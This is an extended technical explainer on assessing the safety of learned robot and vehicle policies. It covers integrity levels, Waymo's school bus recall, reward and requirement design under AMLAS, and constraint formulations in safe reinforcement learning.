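A supplier could truthfully say that the first policy keeps its distance in 99% of encounters, but the policy would seriously injure 40 people a year in one warehouse, 2,000 times the tolerable number.

The least certain input is probably the 1 in 10. If half of all breaches caused a serious injury, perhaps because the pickers wear ear defenders and can't hear the robots, the permitted probability would fall to 1 in a million. It would fall to the same level if the warehouse became busier and each robot met a person once an hour. A robot that meets the requirement in one warehouse may therefore not meet it in another.

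The limit also covers everything that keeps the robot away from people, including the brakes. In the fault tree, the brakes alone fail in 1 encounter out of 100,000, which is twice the permitted probability, so the robot would miss the target even with a perfect policy. If the designer fits brakes that fail once in a million encounters, that leaves $4\times10^{-6}$ for encounters in which no stop command reaches the brakes.

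### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 applies to protective functions such as the fleet's separate cut-off. Analysts first estimate the risk without the function. If this exceeds the tolerable level, the function has to reduce it to that level, and the size of the required reduction determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL). Each step from SIL 1 to SIL 4 represents about ten times more risk reduction. If SIL 4 would not be enough, the designer has to add another kind of protection, such as a fence.

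| Level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

A demand is an occasion when the function has to act. The per-demand column applies when demands come no more than once a year, and the per-hour column when they come more often or the function works continuously.

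The demand rate matters because hardware can break without anyone noticing. Suppose the cut-off develops a dangerous fault twice in a million working hours, and technicians test it every 4,000 hours. A fault stays hidden for half that interval on average, so the probability that the cut-off is broken at a random moment is about

$$2\times10^{-6} \times \frac{4000}{2} = 0.004$$

If demands are rare, this is the probability that the cut-off fails when someone needs it, and it falls within SIL 2. Monthly tests would bring it into SIL 3. But if a demand came every few minutes, testing would hardly help, because a person would step in front of the robot long before the next test found the fault. Dangerous events would then happen about as often as the faults, at 2 per million hours, which is only SIL 1.

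In the fleet, the cut-off has to act whenever the policy fails to stop for a person. If the policy fails in 1 encounter out of 1,000, each robot's cut-off faces 0.8 demands a year, so the per-demand column applies. To stay within $4\times10^{-6}$, the cut-off may fail on 4 demands in 1,000, which requires SIL 2. With the "99% safe" policy, each cut-off faces 8 demands a year, so the per-hour column applies. The limit is then $0.2 \times 4\times10^{-6} = 8\times10^{-7}$ failures an hour, which also requires SIL 2. An assessor who used the per-demand column here would calculate a limit of 4 failures in 10,000 demands and require SIL 3. So the assessor can't choose the right column without knowing how often the policy fails. The calculation also assumes that the policy and the cut-off fail independently, which is doubtful if both have trouble with black trousers.

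### The automotive levels

ISO 26262 adapts this approach to the electronics in cars. Analysts assign each hazard a class for severity, exposure, and controllability instead of calculating a risk. Controllability is the chance that the driver or someone else can prevent the harm.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injury | Very rare | At least 99% of people avoid harm |
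| 2 | Severe injury, survival probable | Under 1% of operating time | At least 90% avoid harm |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injury | 1% to 10% | Fewer than 90% avoid harm |
| 4 | – | Over 10% | – |

The classes determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least demanding, to D. Adding up the class numbers gives the same result as the standard's table: a sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For lower sums, ordinary quality management is enough.

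Suppose a fault stops a car from braking automatically for pedestrians in town. The harm could be fatal (S3), and the car spends much of its time near pedestrians (E4). If at least 90% of drivers would brake in time themselves, the hazard is rated C2 and the result is ASIL C. In a driverless car, only the pedestrian can prevent the collision, so analysts would normally choose C3, which gives the stricter ASIL D.

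Assigning these classes takes a lot of judgement. Changing the exposure class from E4 to E3 would lower the level by one, so the assessor should ask for the data behind each choice. ISO 26262 also lets designers split a requirement between redundant parts. Two ASIL B parts can together satisfy an ASIL D requirement if they are sufficiently independent, but two networks trained on the same recordings may not be.

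### Why software gets a level of rigour

For hardware, engineers can measure the failure rate that comes with a level. A manufacturer can run a thousand brakes until they wear out and count the failures. This doesn't work for software because every copy of a program has the same flaws, so testing a thousand copies on the same inputs gives no more information than testing one. The failure rate also depends on the site, as with the black trousers, and may change with every update. Demonstrating rates as low as those in the SIL table would also take an enormous number of trouble-free hours.

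Both standards therefore require more rigorous development work at higher levels. Under ISO 26262, colleagues may check an ASIL A design in an informal walkthrough, while higher levels call for formal inspections. For ASIL C and D, the standard "highly recommends" semi-formal modelling languages, which are less ambiguous than plain English. These measures make it more likely that someone finds a flaw before the product ships, but they don't establish a failure rate. A supplier can't conclude that its software fails less than once in 10 million hours just because the team followed the SIL 3 process.

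The measures are also a poor fit for a neural network. The code that runs the network may be short and easy to inspect, but the network's behavior depends almost entirely on its weights, which no inspector can read. A network that misses black trousers can still run on flawless code. Newer documents such as ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, are meant to supply measures for training and data.

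A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to dangerous failures of a complete protective function, which here includes everything from the scanner to the brakes. An assessor who hears of a "SIL 3 neural network" should therefore ask which function the network belongs to.

### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. But a network that misses black trousers hasn't malfunctioned, since it is doing what its training produced. ISO 21448 covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) describes the two kinds of insufficiency that the standard addresses. A specification insufficiency is a wrong or incomplete requirement, such as the two-metre slowing distance that is too short for a loaded robot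 on a wet floor. A performance insufficiency is a lack of technical ability, such as a scanner that can't reliably detect dark cloth.

Developers who follow ISO 21448 sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the team knows about them. They deal with known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or restricting where the system operates, for example by keeping robots off wet floors. They look for unknown ones through testing and by monitoring the system in use. *Risk Management Core* (2023), which formally defines risk terms for automated driving, adds that a system carries residual risk even when it behaves as specified.

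A recall by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, is a good example of an insufficiency. Waymo's account is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a stopped school bus sometimes treated itself as an obstruction and drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out. The sensors worked throughout. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, so the hazard came from combining it with the new predictions.

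Even lawmakers have confused the two standards. Nolte and colleagues point out that a German regulation requires automated vehicles to keep at least three seconds from a possible collision at intersections. Manufacturers who depart from this rule must carry out a safety evaluation, and the regulation refers them to ISO 26262 for it. But a car that chooses too small a gap has no electronic fault, so the evaluation belongs under ISO 21448. A warehouse supplier could make the same mistake by relying on a certificate for the robot's computer, which would not show whether two metres is the right distance.

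### Who sets the target

The rest of the fleet example depends on a tolerable rate of 1 serious injury per 10 million robot-hours, which can't be calculated. Under Guide 51, it has to reflect the values of society. The supplier shouldn't choose it alone, because the supplier gains from the sale and the pickers bear most of the risk.

For cars, most lawmakers use human driving as the reference. Nolte and colleagues found that UN and EU rules define a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than with a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, and leaves a minister to work out the principles. The German regulation contains several incompatible limits. One passage allows the general risk typical of local traffic, another requires evidence of greater safety than human-driven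 vehicles, and others assume an absolute notion of safety and require a permit to be withdrawn if hazards to life "cannot be ruled out".

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to decide whether a system is ready. The company uses its own twelve criteria, which Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) set out in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*.

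Comparing a system with human drivers leaves open which drivers count. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so beating it is easier than matching a careful and competent driver. The comparison also depends on where people drive, because crash rates differ between motorways and city streets. The EU rules limit the comparison to the conditions the system is designed for, but the UN regulation does not.

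### Waymo's average and the school buses

On average, Waymo's safety record is very good. In September 2026 the company reported on 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. Compared with human drivers, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone, 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or worse, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo estimates the difference at 841 injury crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

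These are Waymo's own figures, but the results of an independent study are close to them. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, analysed crashes from 2021 to 2024. In those years companies had to report even minor scrapes that a human driver would never mention, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. The crash rate was 68% lower than for human drivers, and the injury crash rate was 81% lower. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. The comparison depends on mileage figures that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so nobody can calculate their crash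 rates. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), argues from such results that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles. In a statement reported by Smart Cities Dive, he warns against overreacting to "a single viral video". GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* adds that people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record. This is a serious argument because keeping the cars off the road could also lead to injuries. On Waymo's figures, there would be about 31 more injury crashes for every 10 million miles that people drove in place of its cars. The fleet was covering about two million miles a week in late 2025, according to NHTSA, so taking it off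 the road for five weeks would have shifted that many miles to human drivers.

The school bus incidents are harder to fit into this picture. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to students who were getting off. Waymo installed a fix by 17 November and filed a recall in December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and the company knew of 12 related traffic citations but no collisions. Waymo said the fix made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin school district had counted five more incidents in November, after the update. The district wanted Waymo to stay away from schools during pick-up and drop-off.

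The incidents continued in 2026, and at least one had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January. A Waymo stopped correctly for a bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A software fix for the priority-vehicle feature would not have prevented this, because the error was in another part of the system. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

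In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had been adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. The query is not a finding against the company. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

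Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, had already concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, written when the NTSB opened its investigation, that the recall did not fully solve the problem. Koopman also objects more generally to judging safety by totals. According to Nolte and colleagues, he and the legal scholar William Widen argued in 2024 that "net harm" is too narrow a measure for automated vehicles because it misses some safety problems. Nolte and colleagues agree that ethical and legal concerns matter, but reply that existing definitions of risk are broad enough to include them.

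The arithmetic supports Koopman. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months and covered very roughly 16 million of the 270 million miles. If a car had hit a child beside a bus in that time, Waymo's injury crashes would have risen from about 185 to 186, and the reported reduction would still have been 82%. An average over so many miles and software versions can't reveal a new hazard that arises only in rare situations. Engineers found this hazard because they looked at how the cars behaved around school buses.

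The same thing could happen in the warehouse. Suppose that in 1 encounter out of 10,000 the person is kneeling to pick something up, and that the policy breaches the separation distance in 1 of every 20 such encounters. If it never fails otherwise, the overall breach probability is

$$0.0001 \times 0.05 = 5\times10^{-6}$$

and the fleet meets its target exactly. Yet anyone who kneels in front of a robot faces 10,000 times the average risk. Few assessors would accept this once they knew about it, especially if a lower scanner would solve the problem for a few hundred euros per robot.

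Adkins's argument is therefore much stronger against taking a fleet off the road than against demanding a repair. Waymo's average is a strong reason for letting its cars keep driving, but not for leaving a known hazard in place when the company can fix it, or avoid it by keeping away from schools for an hour or two a day. Waymo seems to accept that an average isn't enough. In a statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025), one reason given for the twelve criteria is that no single metric can evaluate safety on its own. For the fleet, the assessor could keep the overall target and add a ceiling, say 1 breach in 10,000 encounters, for every situation that the hazard analysis identifies. The policy that fails with kneeling pickers would exceed that ceiling by a factor of 500.

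## Turning a hazard into a requirement that a learned policy can be tested against

The fleet's target, 1 breach of the separation distance in 200,000 encounters, applies to the whole robot, so the developers who train the policy can't use it directly. They need a requirement for the policy itself, a reward that trains the policy to meet it, and a test of whether it does. Each of these can leave out part of what the target meant, and the evidence may then concern something other than the hazard.

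### The chain from hazard to test

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method developed at the University of York. The method derives requirements for the learned component from the safety requirements of the whole system, then follows them through data, training, verification and deployment.

One of their examples is a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. From 50 metres away, the car's object detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. Developers can't test the detector against "correct position" until someone defines it, so the requirement becomes a limit on the boxes the detector draws around people in the image. No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. One of the other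 requirements is that the detector identifies any person present with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever the person's pose.

A detector that draws no boxes satisfies the rule about box size. The accuracy requirement rules out such a detector only if the developers count the right cases. In the warehouse, a person is in the path on 1 mission in 100, so a detector that always reports an empty path is right on 99% of missions. Even if the developers count only the missions with a person, an accuracy of 0.93 means 2,800 missed people a year. That figure doesn't show whether the next reading corrects these misses or the detector keeps missing the person until impact.

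Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that engineers generally can't measure risk on a model directly and have to use substitutes such as error counts. An error count treats all mistakes alike, even though misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than misreading it as 30. Writing requirements is also difficult because people used to fill in what a requirement left out. A forklift driver told to "watch out for pickers" doesn't need a definition of a picker. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and Lawton, 2019) uses the term "semantic gap" for cases where the normal conditions for fully specifying a system's intended function are absent.

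For the fleet, the chain might look like this:

| Step | Content | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A robot does not keep its distance from people | People the analysts didn't think of |
| Requirement on the robot | At most 1 breach in 200,000 encounters | Rare situations that are much more dangerous than the average |
| Requirement on the policy | It fails to command a stop in at most 1 encounter in 1,000 | The assumption that the cut-off works independently |
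| Training signal | A point for each delivery, less a penalty for each step within half a metre of a person | The limit, because enough deliveries can pay for any number of penalties |
| Test | Average penalty per simulated mission | How the penalties are spread over missions, and whatever the simulator leaves out |

Hawkins and colleagues recommend checking the translation itself by expert review, or by simulating a system that obeys the component's requirement and observing what happens. Simulation is particularly useful if the engineers make the simulated component behave as badly as its requirement allows. Suppose the simulated policy misses exactly 1 person in 1,000, and the people it misses all wear black trousers, for whom the cut-off also fails one time in ten. The robot then breaches the distance in about 1 encounter in 10,000, which is 20 times the target, although the policy meets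 its requirement.

AMLAS covers only the learned component. It assumes that the requirements from the system level are correct; these must be justified in the safety case for the whole system. York has separate guidance for that level, called SACE, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*. An assessor who receives only an AMLAS argument therefore still needs evidence for the first two rows of the table.

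### The price of a collision

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that neither of the automotive standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 defines safety in a way that developers could use to design a reward for driving. The simplest reward in the literature subtracts a fixed amount for a collision and nothing otherwise, so a near miss scores the same as passing at a large distance. Other rewards vary continuously with the distance to the nearest vehicle or obstacle.

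In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight checks for such rewards. One check compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but of the nine published rewards for which they could estimate the scores, seven gave the crashing car the higher score.

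A related check gives the collision rate that a reward accepts. If $G$ is the total reward for a drive, there is a probability of success $p$ at which driving and staying parked score equally well:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Knox and colleagues converted this into kilometres per collision. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy would have been acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

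The same check works for the fleet's reward. Suppose a delivery earns 1 point, a parked robot earns nothing, and each breach deducts $K$ points. With one encounter per 100 missions, the target allows 1 breach in 20 million missions. At exactly that rate, running the robot earns the same on average as parking it when $K$ is about 20 million. With a penalty of 1,000 points, running the robot would earn more than parking it even if it breached the distance on nearly 1 mission in 1,000.

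With a penalty of 20 million, the policy would probably learn to stay parked and never learn to drive, because it breaches the distance all the time early in training. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. This seems reasonable, but a policy near the target would almost never incur the penalty in ordinary simulated missions, so the developers would have to stage encounters. They would still need a separate test of the breach rate.

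Penalizing hazardous decisions can reduce them without setting a limit on them. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied AMLAS to a program that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. They defined four hazardous scenarios, such as giving almost no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure. They then retrained the program with a 30-point penalty, chosen by trial and error, for each hazardous decision. Over 984,269 decision points, human clinicians had made 21,489 hazardous decisions. Retraining reduced the program's hazardous recommendations from 20,079 to 18,929, so 94% of them remained.

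The scenarios were also imperfect substitutes for harm. One used central venous pressure to judge whether a patient lacked fluid, which Festor and colleagues call a poor proxy but the closest one in their data. In the low-pressure scenario, clinicians made the "hazardous" choice more than half the time, possibly because they tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. The penalty may therefore have discouraged some sound decisions.

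Developers can also fail to test the requirement because they measure something else. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapted STPA to learned policies by dividing a mission into phases, disturbing the policy in each phase, and using the hazards this revealed to change the reward and the training conditions. The test case was a simulated delivery drone that had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. In still air, it got past a single tree in all 20 trials, which counted as a 100% success rate even though it broke the minimum separation on the way. Success fell to 90% with a cluster of three trees, and to 55% with one tree and a wind of 9 metres per second.

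The analysis was useful because it revealed separation violations that the success rate did not reflect. Senczyszyn and colleagues responded by adding training phases with stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close, but they leave the results for later work. They also conclude that the original policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second, even though it violated their separation constraint with no wind.

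### The York delivery vehicle

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning and works through the whole process for one simulated vehicle. AMLAS was written mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples, whereas a reinforcement learner generates its own data by acting. The adapted method, AMLAS-RL, keeps the original six stages.

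The vehicle has two driven wheels and carries goods to a destination. There are eight unsafe zones and one obstacle along the way, and the zones could damage the goods. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per timestep, whatever it does. It has 48 range readings, 16 each for the destination, the zones and the obstacle.

In the scoping stage, the team set requirements for the vehicle. Domain knowledge gave a minimum success rate of 60%. A HAZOP found that about 20 timesteps or more in unsafe zones, added up over a mission, could put the goods at substantial risk. The team also noted that retrieving a damaged vehicle would endanger the operators. This led to three safety requirements:

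- SR1: the vehicle reaches the destination with energy left, with a probability of at least 0.6.
- SR2: it spends no more than 20 timesteps in an unsafe zone.
- SR3: it collides with the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1. (The printed wording is garbled, but the later formula makes the intention clear.)

The second stage turns these into requirements on the learned component. Because the policy controls the vehicle completely, the team carried them over unchanged. The team also warned the developers that SR2 and SR3 could conflict with reaching the destination.

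The third stage normally specifies datasets, but in AMLAS-RL it produces plans for training, internal testing and verification. Training would begin with 500 episodes in the simulator Safety-Gymnasium, with everything placed at random. Each episode could last up to 500 timesteps, twice the energy limit, to give the vehicle time to explore. An independent team wrote the verification plan, which the developers could not see.

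In the fourth stage, the developers trained the policy with this reward, shown here with its apparently intended signs:

$$R_t = \beta\,(D_{t-1}-D_t) - \begin{cases}0.1 & \text{in an unsafe zone}\\ 10 & \text{in a collision}\end{cases}$$

$D_t$ is the distance to the destination and $\beta$ scales the reward for getting closer. The developers then ran 1,000 internal trials, concluded that the policy met its requirements, and passed it on.

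For the fifth stage, the verification team ran 500 random trials and another 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. They also used 5,000 trials to build a Markov chain, a simplified model that gives the probability of moving from each state to the next. They then analysed the chain with the model-checking program PRISM.

| Measure | Requirement | Internal trials | Random verification trials | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
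|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches destination with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | At most 20 on any mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collides | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues judged that the vehicle met its requirements in general but failed SR1 and SR2 when it started near the obstacle. They advised returning to the third stage to reconsider the plans, so the vehicle never reached the sixth stage, deployment, in which engineers would test it as part of the complete delivery system.

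### What the vehicle's results establish

SR2 limits every mission to 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, but all the figures reported for it are averages. If three missions out of four spent 21 timesteps in unsafe zones and the fourth spent none, the average would be 15.75, slightly better than the reported 15.94, even though three quarters of the missions broke the limit. The true share is probably lower, but the average can't rule this out. If the average is above 20, at least one mission must have exceeded 20. The averages therefore show that the policy violates SR2 near the obstacle, but not that it meets SR2 elsewhere. The team could check this by counting the missions over 20 in the trials they have already run.

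The reward has the same weakness. It subtracts 0.1 points for every timestep in a zone and doesn't account for SR2's limit of 20. Two missions with 20 timesteps each both meet SR2. If the first has none and the second has 40, the second violates SR2, but the total penalty is 4 points in both cases. The policy's inputs also don't include the time it has already spent in zones, so it can't become more careful as it approaches the limit. Nor do they include its remaining energy. The policy can still satisfy SR2 by staying out of the zones as much as possible.

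For SR1, 602 successes in 1,000 trials are too few to establish a rate of 60%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from 57% to 63%. Adding the random verification trials brings the total to 1,500, but the interval still includes rates below 60%, running from 58% to 63%. The vehicle would have needed about 630 successes in 1,000 trials. If its true rate is 60.4%, the team would need about 57,000 trials to show that the rate is above 60%, and improving the vehicle would be easier.

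SR1's failure near the obstacle is equally uncertain, because 144 successes in 250 trials fit a true success rate anywhere from about 51% to 64%. Sending the design back was still right, since the developers have to show that it meets the requirement. SR3 has the best evidence. In the random trials the collision rate is clearly below 10%, though near the obstacle the interval runs from about 5% to 12%. The internal figure of 7.56% is slightly puzzling, because it would mean 75.6 collisions in 1,000 trials.

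The printed formulas contain more serious slips. In the definition of the Markov chain, state 2 means a collision and state 3 means that the vehicle has reached its destination. The properties for the model checker are

$$C1:\ \mathcal{P}[m=2]\ge 0.6 \qquad\qquad C2:\ \mathcal{P}[m=3]\le 0.1$$

where $m$ is the state. With these labels, the vehicle has to crash on at least 60% of missions and may reach its destination on at most 10%. The reported results make sense only with the labels the other way round, so the team probably checked the right properties and printed the wrong ones. The reward has a similar problem. As printed, it subtracts a cost that is already negative, so a collision would earn the vehicle 10 points. Since collisions accumulated much more slowly than successes during training, this too is probably a misprint. But an assessor should ask for the files that the team actually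 ran, because in those files either mistake would reverse the meaning of the evidence.

The reported 17.52 can't have come from the formula for time in unsafe zones, which adds up the timesteps until the vehicle reaches state 2. The PRISM manual page *Reward-based properties* defines such a total as infinite if the probability of reaching the target state is below 1. The vehicle reaches its destination on only 60% of missions and collides on even fewer, so the total would be infinite whether state 2 is labelled as the destination or a collision. The team presumably stopped counting when a mission ended for any reason.

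The result would still be an average, but PRISM can check a limit directly. One example in PRISM's manual bounds the probability that more than 5 errors occur within the first 100 time units. A similar property for SR2 would bound the probability that the vehicle spends more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones. To check it, the team would have to add a counter for those timesteps to the chain's states, which hold only the vehicle's status, its energy, and its distances from the obstacle and the zones.

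Model checking also adds less independent evidence than the extra column suggests, and the 60.4% is closer to another round of testing than to a proof. The remaining energy falls by one each timestep, so it acts as a clock. A chain that includes this clock and takes its probabilities from the frequencies in 5,000 trials should largely reproduce the success and collision rates of those trials.

### Is reaching the destination a safety requirement?

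Imrie and colleagues list SR1 as a safety requirement and call failing to meet it a safety violation, although one that doesn't conflict with the vehicle's main aim. They justify the 60% by saying that the mission needs it. They also mention that retrieving damaged vehicles is dangerous to people, but this supports SR3 much better than SR1, because a vehicle that runs out of energy isn't damaged.

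STPA counts mission failure as a possible loss, and Senczyszyn and colleagues list "loss of mission objective" beside death and injury. Hawkins and colleagues are stricter, limiting safety requirements for a learned component to those that affect operational safety. They say developers should also maintain acceptable performance, because a safe system may otherwise be unfit for its purpose.

The stricter rule is better for an assessor. A vehicle that stayed parked outside the zones would satisfy SR2 and SR3 and fail only SR1. SR1 is needed because nobody would buy such a vehicle, but that is a performance reason. If both kinds of requirement are labeled as safety, a developer could present accepting more collisions to make more deliveries as a trade-off between two kinds of safety.

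Failing to act can sometimes cause harm. One of the hazards for the sepsis program was giving too little treatment, and a stopped robot can block a fire exit. This matters in practice, because if 60.2% of York's internal trials ended at the destination and 7.56% in a collision, about 32% ended with the energy used up. Successful missions averaged 89 timesteps, while nearly a third of the vehicles were still driving after almost three times as long. In the warehouse, the assessor would want a separate safety requirement for where a robot may stop, and could leave the delivery rate to the customer.

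The numbers in SR3 also need to be linked to harm. A collision on 10% of missions may be fine for an illustration, but across the fleet it would damage 400,000 robots a year. The fleet's target is at most 0.02 serious injuries a year, so even if retrieval were the only danger, no more than 1 retrieval in 20 million could seriously injure someone.

Despite these faults, the process was useful. The HAZOP produced a limit on time in unsafe zones before anyone wrote a reward, so the verification team could test the policy against something other than the reward. The trials near the obstacle exposed a weakness that the average over the random trials had hidden, and the developers couldn't tune the policy to those trials because they didn't have the plan. Imrie and colleagues then reported the failure and did not proceed to deployment. They also planned to look for behaviour that earns reward in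 undesirable ways, such as always driving in reverse, which endangers the vehicle's load.

### Checking a translation

An assessor can find most of these problems without retraining anything:

- Take one recorded mission that ended well and one that ended in a collision, and run both through the reward and the formal properties. If the collision scores higher or passes, a sign or a label is wrong.
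- Try some useless policies on paper, such as a robot that never moves or a detector that never reports anyone. Each should fail at least one requirement, and it should be clear whether that requirement concerns safety or performance.
- For each test result, work out the worst behaviour that would produce the same number. If the requirement limits every mission, ask how many missions exceeded the limit.
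- Calculate the collision rate at which the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked, and compare it with the tolerable rate.
- Check that the policy receives the information it needs to meet the requirement. For a limit on accumulated time, this usually includes the time so far.
- Compare the requirement with the unfavourable end of the confidence interval, and do so separately for each dangerous situation in the hazard analysis.
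- Trace every number back to a person who could get hurt or a thing that could get damaged. If the trail ends at "domain knowledge", ask whose it was and what they had in mind.

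## Choosing and reading the constraint in safe reinforcement learning

The York vehicle's developers subtracted a fixed amount of reward for every timestep in an unsafe zone, so enough progress towards the destination could outweigh any amount of time there. Most safe reinforcement learning avoids this by having the designer specify the reward separately from a second quantity, called the cost, that must stay below a threshold. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue for this separation in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* because nobody can tell before training which penalty will produce the behaviour they want.

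The designer still has to choose the kind of constraint. Several kinds look alike in a brief description, but some permit behaviour that no assessor would accept.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how the state changes, a reward $r$, a cost $c$, a threshold $d$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is feasible if its expected total cost is at most $d$, and training searches for the feasible policy with the largest expected reward.

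Many papers discount costs in the same way as rewards, which is hard to justify when the cost represents danger to a person. With the common value $\gamma = 0.99$, a breach two minutes into a fleet mission counts about six millionths as much as one at the start, although a picker hit at that point would be just as badly injured. An assessor should therefore ask for undiscounted costs, which the formulas below use.

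### Which limits imply which

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven kinds of constraint. The four below cover most of what a supplier might offer. Let $c_t$ be 1 if the robot is too close to a person at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $N$ be the number of unsafe steps in a mission of $T+1 = 1{,}800$ decisions.

| Limit on | Formula | Meaning for the fleet |
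|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | $\mathbb{E}[N] \le d$ | Missions average at most $d$ unsafe steps |
| Probability over a whole run | $\mathbb{P}(N=0) \ge 1-\delta$ | At most a fraction $\delta$ of missions have any unsafe step |
| Almost-sure cumulative cost | $\mathbb{P}(N \le d) = 1$ | No mission has more than $d$ unsafe steps |
| Cost at every step | $\mathbb{P}(c_t \le \xi) = 1$ for every $t$ | With $\xi$ below 1, there are no unsafe steps at all |

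"Almost surely" means with probability 1. The limit at every step is the strictest here, and a policy that meets it with $\xi$ below 1 meets all the others. A policy that never exceeds $d$ unsafe steps also averages at most $d$, so the almost-sure limit implies the expected one. The reverse fails because a policy can average at most $d$ even if a few missions have far more unsafe steps.

The expected and whole-run limits are related by a short argument. Whenever anything goes wrong in a mission, $N$ is at least 1, so

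$$\mathbb{P}(N \ge 1) \ \le\ \mathbb{E}[N]$$

An average of at most $\delta$ unsafe steps per mission therefore guarantees that at most a fraction $\delta$ of missions have any. The whole-run limit only guarantees an average of at most $\delta(T+1)$, because a bad mission could be unsafe at every step. For the same reason, it doesn't imply the almost-sure limit. An almost-sure limit of 5 unsafe steps doesn't imply the whole-run limit either, since every mission could have 5.

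Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers*, say that satisfying a CMDP can't provide any safety probability. This is true if the threshold is 25, because the inequality then only bounds a probability by 25, but a threshold below 1 does provide one. Their other objection, that the probability should hold from every permitted starting state, is harder to answer. The expected cost is usually averaged over starting states too, so a robot that always sets off from behind a blind corner may do much worse than the guarantee suggests.

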